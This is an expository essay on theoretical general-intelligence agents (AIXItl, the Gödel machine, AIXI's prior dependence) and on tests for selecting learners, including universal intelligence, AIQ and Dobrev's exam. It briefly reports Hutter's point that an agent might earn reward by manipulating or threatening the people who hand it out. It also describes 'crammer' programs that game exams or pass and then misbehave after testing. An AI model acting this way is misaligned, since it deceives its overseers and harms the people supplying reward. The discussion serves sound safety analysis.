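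1. Before it starts to act, generate every string of $L$ bits and keep those that encode a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the program's claim $w$ is never higher than its actual value $V_\xi^p$.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs for time $t$. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its claim to zero.
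4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
5. Pass the new observation and reward to all the programs, and go back to step 3.

The proof is necessary because AIXItl takes the action of the policy with the highest claimed value. Without it, a program could control AIXItl's actions by printing an enormous number next to a random action. The proof rules out overestimates but still allows underestimates. If one policy has a value of 9 and a claimed value of 3, while another has a value of 8 and a claimed value of 7, AIXItl takes the second policy's action, although the first policy is better. A program whose claimed value is always zero passes the test easily, but it has no influence unless every other claimed value is also zero.

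Hutter therefore guarantees only that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of validity. AIXItl passes over policies that act well but can't justify their actions with a high claim, and policies whose claims are valid but hard or impossible to prove valid. Hutter doubts that good actions often arise without some justification, but concedes that the justification might not translate into a numerical estimate of reward in reasonable time.

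Choosing a new winner at every step creates another difficulty, because a policy may have to continue a plan that a different policy began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, when it is usually better to wait for the next game.

The setup takes time of order $L^2 \cdot 2^L$, and each step after that takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. If policies may be up to a kilobyte long, $2^l$ is about $10^{2408}$, so choosing a single action takes about that many times longer than running one policy. As with $c_p$, unlimited compute would remove this obstacle.

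This procedure chooses among opaque programs, using a proof about each one that covers every history it might face. The proof is about $V_\xi^p$, a weighted average over hypothetical environments, so it doesn't show that a program will earn the value it reports in the one environment where it runs. If that environment has a very low weight in the average, the program can do terribly there without invalidating the value it reported.

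### The Gödel machine

AIXItl has to finish its setup before it can act, and it can never change how it searches for proofs. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts acting at once and can rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof searcher.

The machine begins with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs beside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function $u$, such as expected total reward over the machine's lifetime. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

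$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the present code}).$$

If it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything.

Schmidhuber defends taking the first improvement found, even a small one, on the grounds that keeping the present code also means continuing to search. The utility of keeping it therefore already includes the chance of finding a much better improvement later, and a proof that switching now has higher utility is also a proof that waiting isn't worthwhile. If the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is the best available choice relative to those axioms and the present searcher.

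The proof searcher uses Levin search over programs that write proofs, rather than over the proofs themselves. A short program can write a very long proof, so the searcher may reach that proof much sooner than a blind enumeration would.

Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever always produces a reward. AIXItl would spend an immense time on its setup without pressing the lever. With simple enough axioms, a short proof shows that it is better to interrupt the setup and press the lever.

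In a search for agents, proof has an advantage over testing because it can evaluate a policy without running it. Measuring how much reward a policy collects over a lifetime takes the whole lifetime, so, as Schmidhuber points out, an agent that tested policies this way could try only one. Simulated worlds avoid this limit if someone can specify them exactly. In the real world, an agent can compare the lifetime rewards of several policies only by reasoning about them.

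The Gödel machine misses every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since "humans cannot do much either" where no proof exists. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because people often adopt a change that worked well in trials without proof that it will keep working. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also selects its changes by testing them.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a different objection, which also applies to AIXItl. An agent that proves things about its environment has to assume how probable different environments are. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations based on the same assumptions. In reply to a similar question, Schmidhuber says that one can add axioms for probability and uncertainty, and that researchers regularly prove theorems about methods for uncertain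 settings. That is true, but those theorems also depend on their assumptions, and a proof that rules out mistakes in the reasoning does not justify the assumptions.

### Is AIXI the right specification?

AIXI could supply the specification that a search for a general learner lacks. If it correctly defines general intelligence, only the computation remains, and compute is unlimited by assumption. Hutter writes that the theory reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions".

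The definition leaves the choice of reward to whoever builds the system. Hutter acknowledges that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who hand it out, and regards this as a problem with any successful AI. A policy considered by a selection procedure can therefore have a very high value, and a proof to back its claim, because it would be good at manipulating or threatening those people.

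AIXI also depends on the reference machine, through the weights $2^{-l(q)}$. This matters little for prediction, because the invariance theorem limits the number of extra errors to a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no comparable bound holds for agents.

Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the normal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward is zero forever. They then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and mix the two:

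$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and let rewards range from 0 to 1. AIXI with the prior $\xi'$ starts out about 99 per cent certain that departing from $\pi$ leads to zero reward forever. While it follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence changes this belief. Departing has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01.

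Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then follow $\pi$ and earn a third of the possible reward, although guessing at random would earn half.

The machine behind this prior is universal in the usual sense, and it can run any program written for the original machine with only about seven extra bits. Switching to this machine would hardly affect a predictor's accuracy, but it can make an agent lose almost all the reward it could have earned, because an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes.

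Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built with one universal prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when agents are scored by their average reward under another. They also conclude that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior makes it almost the best there is. Another claim made for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever two policies first differ, some environment rewards one choice forever and the other never.

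These priors are deliberately perverse, and nobody would get one by writing environments in Python. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The results rule out a guarantee that holds for every universal machine, so someone has to pick a good one, and there is no accepted definition of "good". One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt to average over all machines based on how easily they simulate one another failed because the required average doesn't exist.

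Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages differently, putting a prior over all universal machines and updating it on a collection of data. This is meant to model prediction from a training set, and the prediction error per item shrinks towards the lowest possible as the collection grows. But Young also proves that this gives the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's method with single universal machines. Somebody still has to choose the prior over machines, so averaging over them doesn't remove the choice.

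### When no candidate passes

The choice of reference machine can also make selection by proof fail. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a universal machine for which AIXItl never accepts any policy, whatever limits the user sets on program length, time and proof length.

At step $k$, this machine first spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If it finds one, it sets the program's claim to 2, above the maximum possible value of 1. Otherwise it runs the program normally. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds a contradiction and behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof that some program never overrates itself on this machine would imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the list of admitted programs stays empty.

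This is the trick from the sorting example, except that the check is now part of the machine that runs every candidate. All the candidates therefore fail, whereas in the sorting example removing the check left a program that could pass. Moving to stronger axioms would fix this case, but the same construction works against any formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that AIXItl is "needlessly complicated". One can approximate AIXI directly by running a program whose output gets closer to AIXI's choice the longer it runs, and stopping it when time runs out. With enough compute, that would be a simpler way to build the agent. There would also be no need to search for opaque candidates, because the programmer would have written the agent from its definition. The agent would still depend on the reference machine.

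### Exploring enough to escape a bad prior

An agent with a dogmatic prior fails because it never tries actions that could correct its beliefs. Milder versions of this problem affect AIXI under every universal prior. Laurent Orseau proved that there is always a computable environment in which AIXI fails to learn to act optimally. At some point it judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it would miss any better option that appeared later.

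The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then draws again. In the example with the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment without the punishment, so the agent would eventually depart from $\pi$ and discover that no punishment follows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this kind of exploration to alleviate the problem.

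Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment the expected gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. This property doesn't depend on the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* examines eight optimality criteria and finds that only asymptotic optimality is both objective and non-trivial.

The criterion is still a poor test of whether an agent is any good. It sets no deadline, so an agent can pass after behaving badly for any finite length of time. In some environments, an agent that keeps exploring will also eventually enter a trap it can't escape. The criterion compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position, so any action counts as optimal in a trap where no action earns a reward.

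## Universal intelligence and Dobrev's exam for any program

Selection by proof works only for programs that a person or machine can prove things about. A tester could instead let every candidate act in many environments, add up the rewards, and keep the candidate with the highest total. The tester would not need to know how the candidates work, but would have to decide which environments to use and how much each should count.

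### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then take the widest range they can, every environment that a computer could simulate, and give a policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

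Here $E$ is a set of environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the description length of $\mu$. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, as in the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this weighted sum.

Suppose there were only three environments. The first has two buttons, and the same button always gives a reward. The second also has two buttons, but a button gives a reward only if the player didn't press it last time. The third is chess against a fixed opponent. The numbers below are invented, and 10 bits is far too short for chess.

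| Environment | Description length | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program presses buttons at random and scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.079. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.138, although it never wins a game of chess. Perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the total, and would add practically nothing with a realistic description length. For this reason, Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

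Legg and Hutter also rank a series of simple agents. The lowest acts at random, and a better one records the average reward that followed each action and usually chooses the action with the highest average. It can't discover the alternating buttons because it doesn't relate an action to the one before, so an agent that remembers the last two steps ranks higher. An agent that also plans two rewards ahead ranks higher still. In one of their environments, it would climb a playground slide for no immediate reward, because climbing and sliding down yields over five times as much reward as resting at the bottom for the same two steps.

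The score depends only on what an agent does, so it is suitable for candidate programs whose inner workings nobody understands. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

But no computer can calculate $\Upsilon$. The sum has infinitely many terms, the weights depend on description lengths that no program can compute in every case, and each reward is a total over a run that may never end. With unlimited but finite computing, we could keep improving an approximation but never know how close it was.

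### Sampling environments with AIQ

Legg and Hutter suggested that a practical test could generate environments at random. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They write environment programs by choosing random bits until a program is complete, run the agent once in each of the resulting environments, and average the rewards:

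$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N},$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward that $\pi$ collects in the $i$-th of the $N$ sampled environments.

The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ no longer appear, because random bits produce any given 10-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$. Short programs therefore come up more often without anyone having to calculate a description length.

The reference machine is a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions. At each move, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps on a move, since they can't tell whether it would ever finish. About 90 per cent of programs stay within this limit. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign,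 so an agent that acts at random should score zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 moves per environment, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

- Random, which ignores everything and scored zero.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
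- Q(λ), a more general version of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

This is the order they expected. With fewer moves, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking. The others kept their order. MC-AIXI's model of the world takes longer to learn than the simpler agents' tables, so a tester who stopped early would have chosen a weaker agent.

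The ranking also held after small changes to the machine, such as using a different number of symbols or swapping the positions of the reward and the observation. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic language, and they acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. People had designed all six agents for general learning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a search went through billions of programs looking for high AIQ scores.

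An earlier test of this type is the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author published in 1998. Candidates continue sequences of symbols, as in some human IQ tests, and small programs generate the sequences. The C-test also requires calculating the complexity of each sequence, and doing this for a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. AIQ avoids this calculation, though that advantage wouldn't matter with unlimited compute.

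Even with unlimited compute, C-test candidates would only have to predict, never explore or act. Dobrev (2018), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a candidate an observer and adds that the C-test allows no partial understanding. Each sequence has one correct continuation, so a candidate either finds the whole rule or fails. In a complicated world, though, a good learner might understand only a few things and still do fairly well.

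### A test that humans and Q-learning both took

Hernández-Orallo later worked on a test for any intelligent system, whether human, animal or machine. In a master's thesis he supervised, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype to 20 people and to Q-learning. If the test worked, the people should have scored well above Q-learning.

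Each exercise takes place on a small network of cells. Two figures called Good and Evil move around the network in a fixed, repeating pattern. The player gains reward by landing on Good's cell and loses reward by landing on Evil's. People saw coloured cells and abstract symbols. They were told which symbol was theirs and that they should collect as much reward as possible, but they had to discover where the rewards came from.

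A test had seven exercises and 350 moves in total. Each exercise had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves. The people tested were doctoral students, researchers and professors aged 20 to 50. Q-learning did the same exercises separately.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, on a scale where random play would average zero. The difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither had a clear advantage at any network size. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, but nobody had expected a small one.

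People and Q-learning both did worse when the movement pattern was more complex, with correlations of −0.257 and −0.444 respectively. The test therefore seems to have measured some kind of ability, but it didn't distinguish university researchers from Q-learning's simple table of estimates.

Insa Cabrera gives several possible reasons. Most of the people said they didn't understand what was going on until about halfway through, and many found the colours distracting. Insa Cabrera had also tuned Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, while each person took the test once. Insa Cabrera puts more weight on the environments themselves. People are good at reusing earlier knowledge and dealing with other intelligent agents, but randomly generated patterns offer few chances to do either. Legg and Veness also suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms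 better than people.

Insa Cabrera concludes that the prototype can't yet place people and machines on a common scale. This seems right, since Q-learning is plainly not as generally capable as a person. One could instead accept the result and conclude that people are not especially good at universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether humans would score all that highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms. A search that used this prototype with the human average as its pass mark would have accepted Q-learning.

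The thesis also describes a hand-written program that moves towards Good whenever Good is within reach and otherwise tries to avoid Evil. It averaged nearly 0.5 over 10,000 moves in one eight-cell network without learning anything. Q-learning eventually reached about 0.625, but slowly. In a short test, a candidate with the right rule built in could easily beat one that had to discover it. Dobrev similarly objects that tests with Good and Evil contain only one kind of game, so a program that plays it well may be no more general than a chess program.

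### Dobrev's exam

Dimiter Dobrev, a researcher at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, proposes a test with a much wider variety of games. He defines artificial intelligence as any program that scores above a certain mark on a fixed exam:

1. The exam has 1,000 worlds, the same ones for every candidate.
2. In each world, the candidate lives one "life" of up to 1,000 games.
3. Each game lasts up to 1,000 moves.
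4. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.
5. The candidate's IQ is its average result over all the worlds, and the pass mark is 0.7.

The whole exam can therefore take about a billion moves. The candidate starts each world without its rules. It outputs symbols as moves, receives symbols as observations, and must infer the game from its wins and losses. Dobrev compares the exam to a university entrance test in which all applicants get the same problems.

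Dobrev picked 1,000 because it is a round number, and he calls the pass mark arbitrary. He would change the pass mark if it proved far above or below human level, but he also thinks the exam doesn't suit people, because an untrained person wouldn't take notes and would miss patterns in streams of symbols that they might notice in a picture. If so, human scores would be a poor guide to where the pass mark should be.

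Several rules stop candidates from gaining by stalling or giving up. A game that reaches 1,000 moves without a result counts as a draw, and if the next 1,000 moves also bring no result, the candidate gets a loss. If a candidate reaches a dead end where no move is possible, all its remaining games count as losses. If only completed games counted, a losing candidate could protect its average by heading for a dead end. Because of these penalties, Dobrev expects random play to score somewhat less than ½.

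### Making the worlds and discarding dull ones

Each world is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, with up to 1,000 internal states. It takes the candidate's move as input and returns an observation and sometimes a result. The machine's tapes keep their contents between games, so earlier games can affect later ones.

A plain Turing machine filled with random commands would jump about with little structure. Dobrev makes the worlds more orderly by adding several tapes, as well as subprograms that a machine can call from many places. The random choices favour low-numbered states and tapes, so the machine uses some parts of its program repeatedly. If the machine crashes or takes more than 1,000 steps over a move, the exam counts that move as illegal, restores the machine to its earlier condition, and lets the candidate try another.

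Most machines made this way are useless as tests. In some, the player always wins or always loses, whatever it does. Dobrev therefore has a random player live one life in each new world and keeps the world only if that player

- never reaches a dead end,
- wins at least once and loses at least once, and
- gets no more than ten draws or losses for taking too long.

Dobrev estimates that as few as two or three worlds in 1,000 might pass. At that rate, the exam's author would have to generate about 330,000 to 500,000 worlds to find 1,000 usable ones.

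The filter also removes some worlds that would make good tests. Suppose a player can win only by entering a 20-bit code, and the world contains clues to the code. A player who understood the clues could win every game, but a random player would have about one chance in a million per game and would almost certainly lose all 1,000 games. Dobrev's procedure would discard this world as dull. The exam therefore favours games that a player can sometimes win by luck, and may contain few that require a long and precise plan.

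### Global IQ, Local IQ and the crammer

The average over the 1,000 chosen worlds is the candidate's *Local IQ*:

$$\text{Local IQ}(S) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \text{Success}(S, TM_i),$$

where $S$ is the candidate's policy, $TM_i$ is the $i$-th world and Success is the average result of the games there. The *Global IQ* is the average over all the worlds that could have come out of the procedure, weighted by their probabilities:

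$$\text{Global IQ}(S) = \sum_{TM} P(TM \mid \text{interesting}) \cdot \text{Success}(S, TM).$$

The number of possible worlds is finite but enormous, so no real computer could calculate the Global IQ. A computer with unlimited compute could calculate it exactly, because games and lives have a maximum length. This is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, which no finite computer can calculate.

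On a real computer, one has to rely on the Local IQ, but a candidate can have a high Local IQ and a low Global IQ. Dobrev calls such a program a *crammer*, after students who memorise the answers to an exam. The worlds contain no real randomness, so a sequence of moves that wins once will win again if the candidate repeats it from the start. A program could store a winning sequence for each world in the exam and fail in any other.

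Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct an obviously regular sequence that passes them all. They conclude that the definition should be separate from the tests, and Dobrev separates them with his two IQs.

In an earlier paper, *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2012) suggests testing programs from shortest to longest, in worlds that people have written, and taking the first that passes. He argues that with enough varied worlds, a crammer will be longer than a program that can really learn, so the search will reach the learner first.

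This argument doesn't carry over well to the 2018 exam. The exam's worlds come from a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. A crammer can contain a copy of the procedure that made the 1,000 worlds instead of storing them or their solutions. It can then rebuild them all, work out from the early observations which one it is in, and search its own copy for winning moves. Dobrev thinks a student could program the exam as a course project, so this crammer might be fairly short, perhaps shorter than any general learner. Adding more worlds wouldn't make the crammer noticeably longer, because the same code can generate a million of them.

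In 2018, Dobrev proposed testing a suspiciously good candidate on another 1,000 worlds, and then on more if necessary. This is a much better protection than length, as long as the candidate can't produce the new worlds too. If the tester keeps using the same generator, a crammer that contains the generator can produce those worlds. The tester should instead use real randomness, such as dice, and roll them only after the search has settled on its candidate. The number of new worlds needed depends partly on how many candidates the tester has to screen.

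A candidate might also contain Dobrev's procedure for generating worlds without containing the particular random numbers. In a new world, it could consider every machine the procedure might have produced and rule out those that don't fit its experience. It would do well on fresh worlds because its Global IQ really is high. But it might learn nothing in other kinds of worlds, and testing it on fresh worlds from the same procedure can't reveal this.

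### Finding candidates, and the 1,001st game

Dobrev had no candidates to test when he published the exam, but he suggests using it to find some. He dismisses trying every program because there are far too many. A powerful computer could instead breed programs by creating a population, measuring their IQs, combining the best to produce offspring and deleting the worst.

With unlimited compute, the number of programs would no longer prevent a search. Dobrev also objects that nobody would understand the program it found, and writes that "if we are to control a program, we better write it ourselves". He therefore prefers to build artificial intelligence by hand, although his exam works just as well for programs that nobody understands.

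The exam also stops after 1,000 games. By Dobrev's definition, a program qualifies if it scores above the pass mark in those games. He says its later behaviour "will remain undetermined", but hopes it will continue to act intelligently. A program that plays well for 1,000 games and then repeats one move forever would still meet the definition.

Choosing the shortest program that passes would give some protection against a program written to count games and then change its behaviour, because that takes extra code. But a short program can still fail later by accident, for example when its memory fills up. A longer exam would cover more games, but the program's behaviour after the exam would still be untested.

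### A program written from a definition

*The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition* (Dobrev, 2025) replaces the exam with a definition that sets no limit on the length of life. It describes a best possible policy, which no program can compute, and defines artificial intelligence as any computable policy close enough to it. Because the length of life is unlimited, the definition covers the 1,001st game and all later ones, but no finite exam can show that a program meets it.

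The paper also describes a program that is supposed to meet it. At each move, the program does two things:

1. It works out what is going on. It looks for the simplest Turing machines that would have produced everything it has seen so far, given its own moves, and keeps all those of the lowest complexity that works. To avoid waiting forever, it limits how long each machine may run.
2. It decides what to do. It simulates every possible sequence of moves up to $h$ steps ahead in all these machines and chooses a move with the best average prospects, ignoring very small differences.

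Dobrev admits that the program is unusable unless the computer is infinitely fast or the world is extremely simple. He expects its policy to get arbitrarily close to the best one as $h$ increases, but says he can't prove this, so the paper's title overstates what he has shown.

If Dobrev is right, someone with unlimited compute could run this program instead of searching for an opaque one. People would know how it works, much as they would with a direct approximation of AIXI. The program might well pass the 2018 exam, since the exam's worlds are also Turing machines. The search would still be useful for finding a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

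### Whose simple worlds?

All these scores depend on which environments count as simple. Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any environment, one can build a universal machine that gives it half the total weight. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. Every program from the original machine still works, but only with a long row of zeros in front.

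In the example with three environments, suppose chess is the one-bit program and every other program needs ten zeros in front. The weight of chess rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, while the weights of the button environments fall to 1/8,192 and 1/32,768. The chess program now scores about 0.5 and the learner about 0.00013. Although neither program has changed, the chess program's score has gone from a little over half the learner's to more than 3,700 times the learner's.

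Dobrev also conjectured in 2025 that his new definition doesn't depend on the language used to describe worlds, though he says he can't prove that either. The conjecture is hard to accept because Leike and Hutter showed that even AIXI can score close to the minimum under another universal prior.

Nobody would choose Hibbard's machine by accident, but reasonable machines can also favour different skills. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would produce many environments involving lists, while one resembling the logic language Prolog would produce many with logical rules. Dobrev made such a choice when he added subprograms to his Turing machines. The small changes that Legg and Veness tried made little difference to their ranking of six agents, but a search through all programs would be much more sensitive to the choice of machine,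 because it would find whichever program benefits most from it.

Hibbard and Dobrev also disagree about whether simple worlds should count for more. Hibbard notes that preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but here they are test questions, and longer ones are often harder. Dobrev holds that simple tasks should count for more, because failing one is a serious fault and a candidate may solve a hard one by luck. Dobrev's argument seems stronger for rejecting bad candidates, but choosing between two good ones also requires tasks that are difficult for at least one of them.

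### Random worlds and the real one

Hibbard shows that a test fails if it tries to avoid favouring any kind of world by giving them all the same weight. He considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, another is identical except that it gives 0 there, so an agent can't use past experience to predict what comes next. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores ½, including one that acts at random.

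A test of learning therefore has to favour worlds with some regularity. Giving more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions does this, but the regularities of short random programs may have little in common with those of the real world. Legg and Veness found sampled programs of fewer than five instructions uninteresting, and many of those with about 30 seemed "quite incomprehensible". Neither kind involves a task much like finding one's way around a town or learning a trade from someone.

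Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. Similar actions would then usually have similar effects, as they do in the physical world, and an agent could learn from situations similar but not identical to earlier ones. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that includes three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They expect its scores to better reflect real-world performance, but such a machine is much harder to develop. To test social behaviour, Insa Cabrera suggests placing other learning programs in the environments, since random generation would practically never produce them.

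All these changes put more human knowledge into the test, because somebody has to decide which features of reality a general learner should be able to handle.

### Learners that need an education

Dobrev criticises the Turing test for measuring an educated mind, since a candidate that doesn't know English can't pass. He designed his exam to test only the mind without education, which he compares to a computer without software. Each world in the exam is a separate life, which the candidate starts knowing nothing about that world. By his 2012 definition, a newborn baby is already intelligent, though both babies and programs need training before they are useful.

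A newborn baby probably could not pass the exam. A life has at most about a million moves, which is less than 12 days at one move a second, and children take years to become good at learning unfamiliar games. A program that developed in a similar way would still be near the start of its development when each life ended, and would fail in all 1,000 worlds. MC-AIXI's lower rank in short AIQ tests is a mild version of the same effect.

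Legg and Veness mention letting agents train on sample environments before the test as a possible remedy. The tester would then be measuring the candidate together with its training, and would have to decide how much training to allow and in what kinds of worlds. Training worlds too similar to the test worlds would help crammers, while very different ones might not prepare the candidate at all.

A longer exam would also give slow learners more time, and with unlimited compute the extra length wouldn't be a problem. But it would make the exam easier for programs that hardly learn. Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work and doesn't take much intelligence. In the world with the 20-bit code, a program that tries every code in turn will find the right one within 1,048,576 games. If a life lasted ten million games, the program would win about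 90 per cent or more without understanding any of the clues.

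## How much testing a black-box learning algorithm needs

Fresh test worlds protect against a crammer only if there are enough of them, and the number needed depends on how many candidates the search considered. Statistics gives fairly exact figures, which are easy to reach with computer-generated tests but hard to reach with real data.

### Counting the programs that could pass by luck

Suppose a tester picks tests independently and at random from a huge pool, and a candidate either passes or fails each one. A candidate is bad if it would fail more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool. A bad candidate passes one random test with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and passes all of $m$ random tests with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, a bad candidate has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests.

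So 300 tests are enough for a single candidate that somebody chose before picking the tests. A search through all programs of $L$ bits has $2^L$ candidates, and nearly all of them may be bad. By a rule called the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

$$P(\text{some bad program passes all } m \text{ tests}) \le 2^L (1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

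Since $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, this chance is no more than a chosen $\delta$ once

$$m \ge \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For programs up to 100 megabytes, $L$ is 800 million bits, and including all shorter programs adds only about one more. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the formula gives about $5.5 \times 10^{10}$ tests. Almost all of that comes from the $L \ln 2$ term. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million would add only about 1,100 tests.

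Writing 55 billion tests at one per second would take a person about 1,750 years. But 55 billion is tiny compared with the $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs, because the number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the programs, while the number of programs grows exponentially. It is plausible that so few tests are enough, because a 100-megabyte program has no room to store a table of the answers to 55 billion random yes-or-no questions, which would fill about seven gigabytes.

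The bound holds however the programs work, but only if the tests are chosen truly at random. If a short pseudorandom generator produces the tests, as in Dobrev's exam, a crammer that contains the generator can pass them all.

Short programs get a stronger guarantee. The tester can divide $\delta$ among the candidates as Levin search divides computing time, giving each program $p$ the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$. The number of tests needed then depends on the length of the winner, not on the lengths of the other candidates. If a one-megabyte program wins after 55 billion tests, its error rate is almost certainly below about 0.01 per cent. This gives the tester a reason to prefer short winners without assuming that the world is simple. The guarantee holds for any programming language that the tester fixes before picking the tests.

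All these figures are for candidates that pass every test. Where luck plays a part, even the best possible learner fails sometimes, and the tester has to compare scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give the standard bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the scores of all the candidates in a set $\mathcal{M}$ on $n$ tests are within

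$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true values. To measure every program up to 100 megabytes to within one percentage point, the tester needs about 2.8 trillion tests, fifty times as many as before.

### The best of a billion

With fewer tests than this, the winner's score will probably overstate its performance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Even if every candidate's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours candidates that were lucky.

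If equally good candidates are scored with independent, normally distributed noise, the one with the highest score will tend to look better than it is. According to the figures and formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, its score will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three candidates, about two with 30, and about six with a billion.

Suppose a billion programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. The standard deviation of their scores is 1.6 percentage points, so the best program gets about 60 per cent right and appears to do better than chance. With 100,000 questions, the best program gets only about 51 per cent. The problem is much worse in an exhaustive search, because the candidates include a program for every possible pattern of 1,000 answers, so one of them is certain to score 100 per cent.

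The optimizer's curse is weaker when some candidates really are much better than others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their simulated figures. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a Bayesian remedy, which is to pull each score towards the value expected before the test. If the candidates came from an enumeration of all programs, the pull would have to be very strong, because nearly all programs are useless.

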